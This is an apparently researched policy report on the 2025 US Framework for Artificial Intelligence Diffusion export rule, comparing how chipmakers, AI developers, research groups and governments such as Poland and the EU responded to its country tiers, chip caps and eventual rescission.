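# Comments on the 2025 AI Diffusion Export Rule by AI Companies, Chipmakers and Governments

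## The rule, its comment period and its announced rescission

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the Diffusion rule) was a US export regulation on advanced AI chips and the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and invited public comments until 15 May. Chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers, research groups and foreign governments took positions on it, some in comments to BIS and others in blog posts, letters and submissions elsewhere. Shortly before the comment period closed, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS never enforced the rule, but it remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026.

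### What the rule required

Earlier US controls on AI chips targeted particular destinations. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences (government permission for a given export) for sales to China. A year later it extended the requirement to more countries, and to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, wherever those companies operated. BIS was concerned that foreign military and intelligence services could use even small numbers of chips, whereas the Diffusion rule dealt with large numbers of chips anywhere in the world.

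The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) starts from the fact that training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of chips, so a government that controls where those clusters are located has some control over who can build the models. BIS feared that such models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and serve mass surveillance. It saw a risk in every destination, including allied countries, that exported chips would be diverted to buyers or countries not allowed to have them, and it cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. BIS also argued against a blanket ban, because foreign firms might find uses for AI that American firms would miss and American developers might need large data centres overseas.

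The rule required a licence for advanced chips going to any country. BIS relaxed this requirement to very different degrees for three groups of countries, which lawyers and commenters soon called tiers. Tier 1 held the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose them because their governments had measures against diversion and their firms were likely to use AI in ways that served common security interests, though many commenters would dispute the selection. Companies based in Tier 1 could generally buy chips without a licence once they had certified that they would meet certain conditions. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, of which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence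 Diffusion Framework* lists 22, including China and Russia. BIS kept its existing strict rules for this tier. Tier 2 contained all other countries.

Buyers in Tier 2 had three ways to obtain chips. For all three, BIS measured quantities in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Because few people are familiar with TPP, most commenters converted the figures into equivalent numbers of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip.

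License Exception LPP, for small orders, let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100-equivalents, without a licence. Larger purchases needed a licence, and BIS would presume approval until the buyer's country reached its cap, a total of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents, for 2025 to 2027. After that, BIS would refuse further applications. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100%.

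A data-centre operator could also apply for advance approval as a validated end user, and its chips would then not count against the country cap. The universal form of this status (UVEU) was open to companies from Tier 1 and let them build in any country outside Tier 3, provided they kept no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The national form (NVEU) was also open to companies from Tier 2 and covered one country at a time. Its limit rose from 633 million TPP per company at the start of 2025 to about 5.1 billion in 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep such data centres roughly 12 months behind the clusters that would train the most advanced models.

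The rule also introduced a licence requirement for model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. It covered only closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, and it did not restrict the use of a model through an online service. BIS reasoned that a single theft could be irreversible because the thief could immediately copy the weights around the world.

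### Rules first, comments afterwards

An American agency normally publishes a proposal, collects comments and then issues a final rule. An interim final rule takes legal effect on publication, and the agency may revise it in response to later comments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, exempts export rules from the usual requirements to publish a proposal, take public comment and delay the effective date. BIS relied on that exemption only in part. The Diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 for some security conditions. BIS said the delay would give companies time to study the rule and comment on it before they had to comply.

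Industry had objected to this procedure before the rule came out. In *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), a letter of 20 December to the White House, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and four other technology associations complained of a lack of "meaningful and substantive stakeholder engagement". They had also heard that officials were classing the rule as "not economically significant". The threshold for that label was $200 million, and they pointed out that the AI industry was worth many times that.

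A second letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), went to President Biden on 13 January 2025, the day BIS released the rule. Its six signatories, including the National Association of Manufacturers and the chip-equipment association SEMI, noted that BIS had issued neither a proposed rule nor an advance notice of one. They said BIS had abandoned regulatory norms at "the 11th hour" and would leave a new administration, which had taken no part in the drafting, to deal with any mistakes. Three months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, also said that BIS had acted "without formal industry consultation". It blamed this for a framework it considered poorly calibrated and uninformed by market data.

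These complaints had little legal force, because the statute plainly allowed what BIS did, but they were stronger as criticism of how BIS prepared the rule. BIS's preamble describes a year of work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, the intelligence agencies and technical experts, but doesn't mention formal consultation with the companies that would have to apply for the licences. The published text calls the rule a "significant regulatory action", but its only estimate of the burden is for paperwork, about 800 additional submissions, and it gives no figure for lost sales. The associations did know the outline of the country caps by December, however, and the chip association complained specifically about a lack of formal consultation, which does not rule out informal contact.

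Comments on the rule were due the same day exporters had to start complying with it, so BIS could not have read or acted on the last comments before then. The Semiconductor Industry Association filed 30 days early for this reason.

### Who filed, and who spoke elsewhere

Comments on a federal rule go into a docket, a public file on regulations.gov. The docket for this rule, BIS-2025-0001, had 67 comments on 17 May 2025, two days after the deadline, according to the Federal Register's data on the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

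Eight of the filers are identifiable. Two are trade associations, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the European group DIGITALEUROPE, and one is an AI developer, Anthropic (*Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The other five are research and policy organisations: the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI; *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS; *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*), and the libertarian Cato Institute, through one of its scholars.

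Several of the most vocal parties are missing from that list. Oracle's views come from *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* and *America Last*, two blog posts by Glueck (2025), an executive vice president. Nvidia published its own statement, which survives in part in OODA Loop's *NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration’s Misguided AI Diffusion Rule*. The table lists these statements and the two association letters alongside the filed comments.

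| Date | Author | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | SIIA, TechNet, CCIA, ITI and the Semiconductor Industry Association | Letter to the White House |
| 5 January 2025 | Oracle (Glueck) | Company blog |
| January 2025 | Nvidia, as reproduced by OODA Loop | Company statement |
| 13 January 2025 | NFTC, ITI, NAM, SEMI, STLC and the Semiconductor Industry Association | Letter to the President |
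| 4 February 2025 | Oracle (Glueck) | Company blog |
| 15 April 2025 | Semiconductor Industry Association | Docket |
| 29 April 2025 | Anthropic | Docket |
| 29 April 2025 | CNAS | Docket |
| 9 May 2025 | DIGITALEUROPE | Docket |
| 14 May 2025 | MIRI | Docket |
| 15 May 2025 | FDD | Docket |
| 2025 | IAPS | Docket |
| 2025 | Cato Institute scholar | Docket |

No docket filing by Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft, OpenAI or any government has been found, and their positions are known from statements made elsewhere. They may still have filed, because the eight identifiable filers account for only about one in eight of the comments. A company may also leave the filing to its trade association. A filed comment responds to the rule's published text, while some of the outside statements, including the December letter and Oracle's first post, responded to reports or drafts of a rule that BIS had not yet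 released.

### A request not to pause, and a rescission

Anthropic anticipated that the new administration might want to rewrite the rule, and asked it to keep the existing rule and its deadlines in place in the meantime. It argued that Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips ahead of 15 May, and that any delay would give them more time to buy through third countries, so they would already have the chips when a better rule took effect. Anthropic thought this was an especially bad time for a delay because it expected very powerful AI within 18 to 36 months.

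Anthropic's main evidence was the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still sell to China until the US government restricted it in April 2025. Before the restriction, Chinese firms had ordered 1.3 million of them for $16 billion, on top of about a million shipped in 2024. Anthropic also pointed out that China's imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands nearly doubled in the first eight months of 2023 as controls tightened. These cases show that Chinese buyers hurry when they see a control coming, but they concern direct, lawful sales to China, while the argument against a pause depends on purchases through third countries. For those purchases, Anthropic cited smuggling cases but did not estimate how much a few months' delay would add.

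On 7 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal the framework, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The same day, the White House office that reviews regulations disclosed that it had received a rescission notice from BIS, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Diffusion Rule Recision to OMB* (2025). A formal press release followed, dated 12 May in the PDF and 13 May on the webpage. Three of the six filed comments with known dates arrived after the news of 7 May. MIRI's comment, filed on 14 May, gave advice on US chip export policy in general as well as on the rule.

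BIS's stated reasons for rescinding the rule were similar to the industry's. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes a statement in which the agency called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one that would ensure American dominance in AI. The press release described the policy as "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Commerce said it would address diversion, the problem that had motivated the rule, by strictly enforcing existing controls. Alongside the press release, BIS issued guidance on chips used to train AI models and on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, the latter mentioned in the title of Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

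### Eighteen months on the books

A press release cannot repeal a regulation, and the notice BIS said it would publish in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, did not appear. The rule therefore remained legally binding, although BIS had promised not to apply it. "Either fix it or don't," said Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, at a meeting of a technical advisory committee in June 2025. She would have advised clients to comply with the rules as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

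In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS described plans to rescind "portions" of the framework and replace it with a more streamlined one. The agency sent a final rule under that agenda entry to the White House for review in February 2026, then withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Two months later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the matter at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), notes that the May 2025 webpage said BIS had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said "initiated". Commerce told the GAO that "initiated" was accurate, because it had only begun the process and the framework remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The GAO accepted this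 and concluded that the Diffusion rule was still legally in effect.

The GAO took a different view of the promise not to enforce, which Commerce described as ordinary discretion over how to use its staff. The GAO replied that a policy covering every exporter, with no end date, suspended the licensing duties themselves. The announcement was therefore a rule in its own right, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it could take effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion rule, because the government has five years to pursue a violation and a later change of policy could expose past sales to enforcement.

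BIS's decision not to enforce the Diffusion rule also cast doubt on older controls. The rule had merged the existing licence requirements for the most advanced chips into a single worldwide requirement. Once BIS stopped applying that requirement, it became debatable whether the older, narrower ones still applied. This probably led to a dispute in 2026 about Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. On 31 May, BIS stated in guidance that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, to any firm whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the firm is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that such firms may have been able to buy without licences for 18 months, and that Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap. If there was one, it was a version of the third-country window that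 Anthropic had warned about, though nobody has established how many chips went through it.

Warren raised a similar problem in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). A separate January 2025 rule requires chip factories to vet the companies that order advanced chips from them. Warren argued that this rule depended on the licence requirement that BIS no longer enforced, and that factories such as Taiwan's TSMC could therefore again produce chips for unvetted intermediaries.

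*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 19 November 2026, "formally rescinds" the regulations that implemented the Diffusion rule. Its summary states that BIS never enforced them. The new rule is mainly about other export controls. It restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned buyers are exempt from the licence requirement, subject to reporting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), the rule also restores the earlier licence requirements for China and other countries of concern, and narrows the ways chip factories can avoid treating an order as one for controlled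 chips.

As of December 2026, the tiers, the country caps and the licence for model weights are no longer law. The replacement is also an interim final rule. It took effect the day it was published, and the public has 60 days from that date to comment.

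## Country tiers: which governments should be trusted with chips

The November 2026 rule is still stricter for some countries than others, so the dispute over the 2025 tiers remains relevant. Commenters disagreed about which countries belonged in Tier 1 and what a country should have to show to qualify.

### Two tests and a bare list

BIS chose the Tier 1 countries by two tests, which the Semiconductor Industry Association quoted in its comment. The first was whether the government had measures to prevent chips from being diverted to other countries. The second was whether firms using chips within the country were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests.

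The regulation's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists the 18 partners that BIS chose, ten of them EU members. It gives no scores or thresholds that would show an excluded government where it had fallen short. A second list, for Tier 2 governments that had given security assurances, was empty. Being on it would have raised a country's cap but would not have moved the country into Tier 1.

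A company's treatment depended on both where its ultimate parent had its headquarters and where it wanted to put the chips. A Polish company building a data centre in Germany could not use the licence exception open to its German competitors.

Tier 2 countries had very different relationships with the United States. Poland belongs to both NATO and the EU, while Switzerland belongs to neither. India and Israel are US security partners outside NATO. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia already needed licences under controls from 2023, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described in January as the origin of the Diffusion rule. The licence requirement was new for Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel.

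### Europe's objection to a divided market

The European Commission objected on 13 January 2025, the day BIS released the rule. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, its technology and trade commissioners said the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Virkkunen also called Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, and asked her to put every EU country in Tier 1, according to an answer Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs gave to parliament.

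The rule left 17 of the 27 EU members in Tier 2. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (Wójtowicz and Zaręba, 2025) pointed out that these included every country that had joined since 2004. The foreign ministers of three of those newer members warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and of harm to their countries' AI industries in the *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* (Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

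DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association whose members represent more than 45,000 businesses, filed the same objection. It argued that dividing EU members between tiers was unfair and would cause economic and security problems, because they had a single market and increasingly shared security interests. It asked BIS to treat the EU as one entity and put all of it in Tier 1. It also listed Switzerland among the partners the rule had harmed, but its request covered only EU members and would have left Switzerland in Tier 2.

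The headquarters condition supports DIGITALEUROPE's complaint, because two companies operating in the same market would have bought chips on different terms. But the single market also makes the diversion test harder to apply. Goods cross the EU's internal borders without customs checks, so if the whole bloc were in Tier 1, a smuggler could route chips through whichever member had the weakest export controls. Splitting the bloc into tiers only partly solves this, since a smuggler can also drive chips from Germany to Poland. DIGITALEUROPE offered no evidence on how well the 17 excluded countries police their exports, which BIS would have needed to judge the request by its own test.

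### Poland asks for a reason

Poland's campaign is the best documented of any government's. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister responsible for digital affairs, called the decision "incomprehensible" and said Washington had not told Poland beforehand. A deputy foreign minister raised it with the US ambassador the same day, and the American side promised political and technical consultations, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). In February, Gawkowski discussed it with Vice President JD Vance at the AI summit in Paris.

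It is less clear whether Poland filed a comment. Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025) reported that the new administration would review feedback from Poland, other countries and companies until 15 May. That date matches the docket's deadline, but Poland could have sent its feedback through the embassy instead. Standerski (2025), the deputy digital minister, told parliament that the embassy was in direct contact with the American authorities.

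Dariusz Standerski also said that the outgoing Biden administration could not give Poland a specific reason for placing it in Tier 2, according to GrayCyan's *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*. Without one, Poles mainly cited their country's record as an ally. PTI's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), from Polish technology associations, pointed to Poland's missions in Afghanistan and Iraq, its purchases of American weapons and its role on NATO's eastern flank. A government reply published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, said that Polish cybersecurity teams work with the NSA, the FBI and US Cyber Command, and credited Polish operations with exposing Russian cyber campaigns.

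This is reasonable evidence of shared security interests, which the second test covers. The first test requires evidence about routine enforcement, such as whether Polish officials check where re-exported chips end up and how they have handled suspected diversion. Poland could have tried to fix any weakness BIS found there, but only if BIS had said what it was.

The cap would have had little immediate effect on Poland. Standerski told Polish radio that the country was using less than 10% of its limit (Notes from Poland, 2025), which implies fewer than about 5,000 H100-equivalents. Approved operators could also have built data centres in Poland without counting towards the cap. Standerski was more worried about later investment in Poland and its neighbours. His concern seems fair, because a company planning a large data centre could avoid the extra approvals by building it in a Tier 1 country.

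Switzerland, India, Israel, the UAE and Saudi Arabia left no comparable record of objections. None of the five is known to have filed a comment, though any of them could have filed one of the 59 comments from unidentified commenters. This report found no official Swiss, Indian or Israeli statements on the rule.

### Four other ways to sort countries

The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted Tier 1 to match two existing country groups in US export regulations, A:5 and A:6, which it called low-risk, instead of a new list. These groups reflect security risk, foreign policy and membership of international export-control regimes, and exporters already use them to comply with other rules. Poland, Switzerland and India are in A:5 and Israel is in A:6, so all four would have moved to Tier 1. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are in neither group.

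The association said that "more than twenty NATO allies" had "inexplicably" ended up in Tier 2. The correct number is 19, because 13 of NATO's 32 members were in Tier 1: the United States, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The mistake hardly weakens the argument, since most members were still in Tier 2.

More seriously, BIS did not design the older groups to measure the risk of AI chips reaching China. Group A:6 includes Singapore. Anthropic noted that prosecutors there alleged that local firms had arranged to send servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The case could indicate weak controls or a government willing to enforce them. BIS evidently still had concerns in November 2026, when it required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore.

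OpenAI proposed keeping three tiers but changing the criteria (Lehane, 2025). It did so outside the docket, in a submission of 13 March 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing an AI action plan. Tier 1 would be open to countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" by using AI in ways that gave their citizens more freedom, and that presented a relatively low risk of diversion. Tier 2 would contain only countries with a history of failing to stop controlled chips and other American technology from reaching Tier 3. Tier 3 would contain China and a small group of countries aligned with it.

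OpenAI's proposal would have shifted the burden of proof. BIS had put a country in Tier 2 unless it passed both tests, whereas OpenAI would have required evidence of past failures. Lehane presented the change partly as a way to win customers for American AI before Chinese companies did, and OpenAI itself stood to gain from a larger open market.

However, OpenAI's definitions don't cover every country. A government with no record of diversion and no interest in democratic principles would fit neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2, while one that had committed to those principles but repeatedly let chips be diverted would partly fit both. Lehane did not say who would judge whether a country's use of AI promoted freedom, or whether a written promise would be enough.

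Under OpenAI's proposal, Tier 1 data centres could be barred from using Chinese equipment such as Huawei chips and from serving the military or intelligence agencies of Tier 3 countries. Tier 2 buyers could still obtain advanced chips if they met the same requirements and added further safeguards, including technical protections built into the hardware. OpenAI also wanted a transparent process for moving countries from Tier 2 to Tier 1, which would have addressed Poland's complaint about unexplained decisions.

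Anthropic supported the rule but also thought countries should be able to move. A country with strong data-centre security and technology controls could change tiers and obtain more chips, possibly after signing an agreement with the United States on preventing smuggling. For countries at high risk of smuggling, Anthropic would have made an agreement compulsory before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. It set three conditions:

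- The country must align its export controls with those of the United States.
- It must take security measures against chip smuggling and against China's remote use of its computing power.
- It must stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

Anthropic's conditions cover what a government does about China but not how it treats its own citizens. They are easier to check than a commitment to democratic principles, though an agreement would still need inspections and penalties to have much effect. Anthropic did not specify how officials would decide which countries were high-risk. One smuggling case it cited ran through a company in South Korea, a Tier 1 country, so a single incident could hardly be enough to classify a country as high-risk.

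CNAS, a Washington research organisation, considered a country's capacity as well as its trustworthiness. *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), the summary of CNAS's filed comment, recommended "cap-like restrictions" on countries able to overtake the United States in AI, and named the UAE and Saudi Arabia. CNAS wanted other countries to keep easy access to small quantities of chips, so that businesses around the world would build on American technology. It also acknowledged that the rule's complexity had alarmed international partners, and recommended that Washington promote American AI abroad alongside any restrictions.

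Restrictions on the Gulf states might not preserve the American lead. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, warned that Tier 2 countries with large AI plans, including India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, might turn to alternative AI technologies in which China was the de facto leader. Whether they could do so depends on how many competitive chips China can export.

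### Poland and the UAE under each proposal

The table shows how the proposals would apply to six Tier 2 countries. Where a commenter did not name a country, the entry follows from the commenter's criteria.

| Proposal | Poland | Switzerland | India | Israel | UAE and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
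| DIGITALEUROPE | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| OpenAI (Lehane) | Tier 1 if diversion risk is low | Tier 1 if diversion risk is low | Tier 1 if diversion risk is low | Tier 1 if diversion risk is low | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Tier 2, could move up | Tier 2, could move up | Tier 2, could move up | Tier 2, could move up | Tier 2, could move up; agreement needed for large data centres if smuggling risk is high |
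| CNAS | Easy access to small quantities | Easy access to small quantities | Easy access to small quantities | Easy access to small quantities | Cap-like limits |

Poland is the easier case because every proposal would have given it Tier 1 status, a way to earn that status, or easy access to small quantities of chips, which were all it needed in 2025. A review of Poland's export enforcement would probably have been enough to choose among these options.

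The UAE is harder to place in a tier because the proposals call for different evidence. The Semiconductor Industry Association's approach uses only the existing country groups. Under OpenAI's proposal, officials would have to examine the UAE's record on chip diversion and decide what a democratic commitment means for a federation of hereditary monarchies. Under Anthropic's conditions, they would examine Emirati export law, the customers of Emirati data centres and ties between Emirati companies and the Chinese military.

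The UAE could meet all three of Anthropic's conditions and still raise CNAS's concern, because enough chips could make it a leading AI power even if none left the country. Anthropic had a related worry, that some countries would offer American companies hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy resources to build the most advanced data centres abroad. To assess these risks, officials would need to know how much computing power the UAE planned to install, who would own it and how much the United States was building at home. BIS's two tests did not directly cover any of this, but its caps and its limits on approved data-centre operators did.

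### From tiers to negotiated deals

The Trump administration dealt with the Gulf states bilaterally. In May 2025, the same month it announced the rule's rescission, it announced major AI deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. A CNAS (2025) commentary that July described both steps as early signs of a shift from restricting American AI technology to promoting it abroad. The deals are the clearest available evidence of what the two governments wanted. Neither is known to have filed a comment in the docket, but both negotiated a promise of the access that the tiers would have limited.

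The deals revived the argument over safeguards. A group of senators asked for guardrails to keep technology sold to the two countries from reaching China and Russia, according to The Cipher Brief. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, also wanted safeguards that the United States could verify. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, examined the uncertainties in the partnerships and recommended a general framework instead of individual transactions. BIS never applied the Diffusion rule's caps, so they did not limit the deals.

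In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that country-by-country bargaining could lead the United States to give away valuable technology for illusory trade concessions, or create a logjam that accidentally stopped exports. It expected the administration to keep the 2023 controls on Middle Eastern countries and to add restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, which had become smuggling hotspots. The November 2026 rule required licences for both.

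PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland* reported that Poland's embassy thanked the administration for rescinding the rule. In the announcement of the rescission, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" but did not name them.

The EU later negotiated its own terms in an August 2025 trade deal with the United States. The deal included $40 billion of American AI chips and security standards to prevent technology from leaking to "destinations of concern", according to *EU to curb AI chip flows to China as part of US trade deal* (Bermingham, 2025). It combined access to chips with a commitment to prevent their diversion, much as Anthropic had proposed for individual countries. It also treated the EU as one party, as DIGITALEUROPE had asked.

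The dispute over trust continued in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds. The European Commission began assessing the consequences for European users. It warned that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, and Virkkunen again said that Europe was "not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026). She also called for Europe to quickly adopt measures to reduce its dependence on American and Asian technology.

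## Limits on chip numbers: country caps, small orders and smuggling

A country's tier determined whether it faced a cap on American chips. Commenters disagreed about how high the caps should be and whether to have them at all. Chipmakers and cloud companies wanted BIS to drop them. Anthropic wanted to keep them and to shrink the orders that buyers could place without a licence. Both sides said they wanted to hold China back. The chipmakers and cloud companies expected buyers who could not get American chips to choose Chinese ones, while Anthropic worried that American chips sold abroad would end up in China.

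### How many chips the limits allowed

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP, the rule's measure of computing power, is 990 times 16, or about 15,800. The country cap of 790 million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, and the small-order limit of 26.9 million TPP to about 1,700.

Newer chips use up the same limits faster. Anthropic put Nvidia's GB200, released in 2024, at 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 40,000.

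| Limit | TPP | H100s | GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 670 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 19,750 |
| National validated end user, start of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 15,800 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | about 5.1 billion | 320,000 | 127,000 |

Buyers would have received the same computing power in fewer, more powerful chips. Even so, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the small-order limit "already outdated". Some of its members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP over two years, and those members expected future products to double or triple it again. As ordinary business systems grew more powerful, more of them would have needed a licence. BIS allowed for such growth in the limit for national validated end users, which was to rise eightfold by 2027, but it scheduled no increase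 in the country cap or the small-order exception.

### What American cloud companies could build abroad

American cloud companies with universal validated status were exempt from the country caps, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could put at most 25% in Tier 2 countries, and at most 7% in any one of them. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in Poland, more than Poland's cap.

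Glueck, the Oracle executive, divided the 25% limit for all Tier 2 countries by the 7% limit for each one and concluded that the rule effectively shrank 143 countries to three and a half. That is true only of a company that used its full 7% in every country it entered. A company that put 1% of its computing power in each country could have served 25.

Glueck made a stronger objection to the percentages themselves. A company could raise its foreign allowance by installing more chips in the United States, even chips used for video games, without making its foreign data centres any safer. The percentages make more sense as a way to keep construction in the United States, which is why Anthropic supported them.

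The Semiconductor Industry Association also predicted that universal status would create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies, at the expense of smaller American ones. Oracle would probably have been one of the large companies, but it disliked the conditions for getting the status. Applicants had to meet FedRAMP High, a US government security standard for cloud services that hold sensitive unclassified federal data. According to Glueck, no data centre abroad met the standard, because one of its controls requires a location under US jurisdiction.

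### The case against country caps

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members sell the chips, pointed out that India and Luxembourg had the same cap. The cap allowed roughly one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 13 in Luxembourg. A uniform cap would be easier to defend if it limited the size of a single cluster, since a cluster that can train a dangerous model is a concern in any country. But BIS capped the national total, so India could have reached its limit with thousands of small installations in banks and hospitals.

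The association also warned that one large cloud company could use up a country's whole cap. Companies would then apply early and ask for more than they needed, either to secure a supply or to shut out competitors. Validated status would have eased this problem for the companies that obtained it. The association objected to the treatment of repairs because, in some cases, replacing a broken chip with an identical one would have used up more of the cap without adding any computing power.

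The association's most technical objection was that BIS would count the same chips several times. Unfinished chips often cross several borders during production, and a separate BIS rule from January 2025 presumed that most advanced wafers and dies (the silicon used to make finished chips) were for data centres. The association argued that the same chips would therefore use up part of the cap of each country along the route. In its hypothetical example, chips totalling 0.9 million TPP counted as 2.7 million.

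The larger figure is a sum across countries, so it does not mean that any one country's cap would shrink three times as fast. The harm would fall on countries that package chips for the rest of the world, because they could use up their caps on products they soon exported. But BIS had created an exception for chips in development, production or storage. The association criticised that exception for leaving out repairs, but did not explain why most of the shipments in its example would fall outside it.

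In its blog post *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft wanted to remove the caps but keep the data-centre security standards, which required that chips go to certified data centres and that operators guard against diversion and misuse. It objected that the caps made customers in Tier 2 countries doubt whether they could buy enough computing power in future. That doubt could put off customers long before their country reached its cap. OpenAI also called for an end to country caps.

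Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and had data centres in many Tier 2 countries. Its proposal would have let it expand in those countries. Strict security standards would also have cost it money, but large operators can afford them more easily than small competitors.

Oracle, which sells cloud services worldwide, argued that most of the chips the rule covered were harmless. Glueck's examples included chips that ran a national health system, detected money laundering for a bank or powered accounting software. He noted that the operator of a cloud data centre owns the chips and knows where they are. He also argued that clusters large enough to train the most advanced models use too much electricity to hide. These points apply best to data centres run by American cloud companies. They do little to address sales of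 servers to other buyers, where most known smuggling cases began. Customers can also misuse a cloud company's chips remotely.

In its January 2025 statement, Nvidia went further than Oracle or Microsoft. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, wrote that the rules "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would cover technology already found in gaming PCs. He did not mention smuggling. Nvidia had more at stake than any other company because it held over 80% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and was seeking government customers in the Gulf, according to Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*.

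### Scarce chips and power equipment

Anthropic gave an economic reason for the caps as well as a security one. It argued that chips and electrical grid components were so scarce that companies could not build enough data centres both in the United States and abroad in the near term. Without limits, it said, lower costs would draw construction overseas, and the United States could depend on foreign data centres within three to five years. Anthropic compared this to the decline of American chipmaking, from 40% of world production in 1990 to 12%, and to China's dominance in solar panels and batteries.

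This argument works better for chips than for electricity. If chipmakers can sell everything they make, a chip sold to Warsaw is one fewer for American data centres. But a cap on foreign sales does not add power plants or grid connections in the United States, and if those are the bottleneck, American companies could not power the extra chips.

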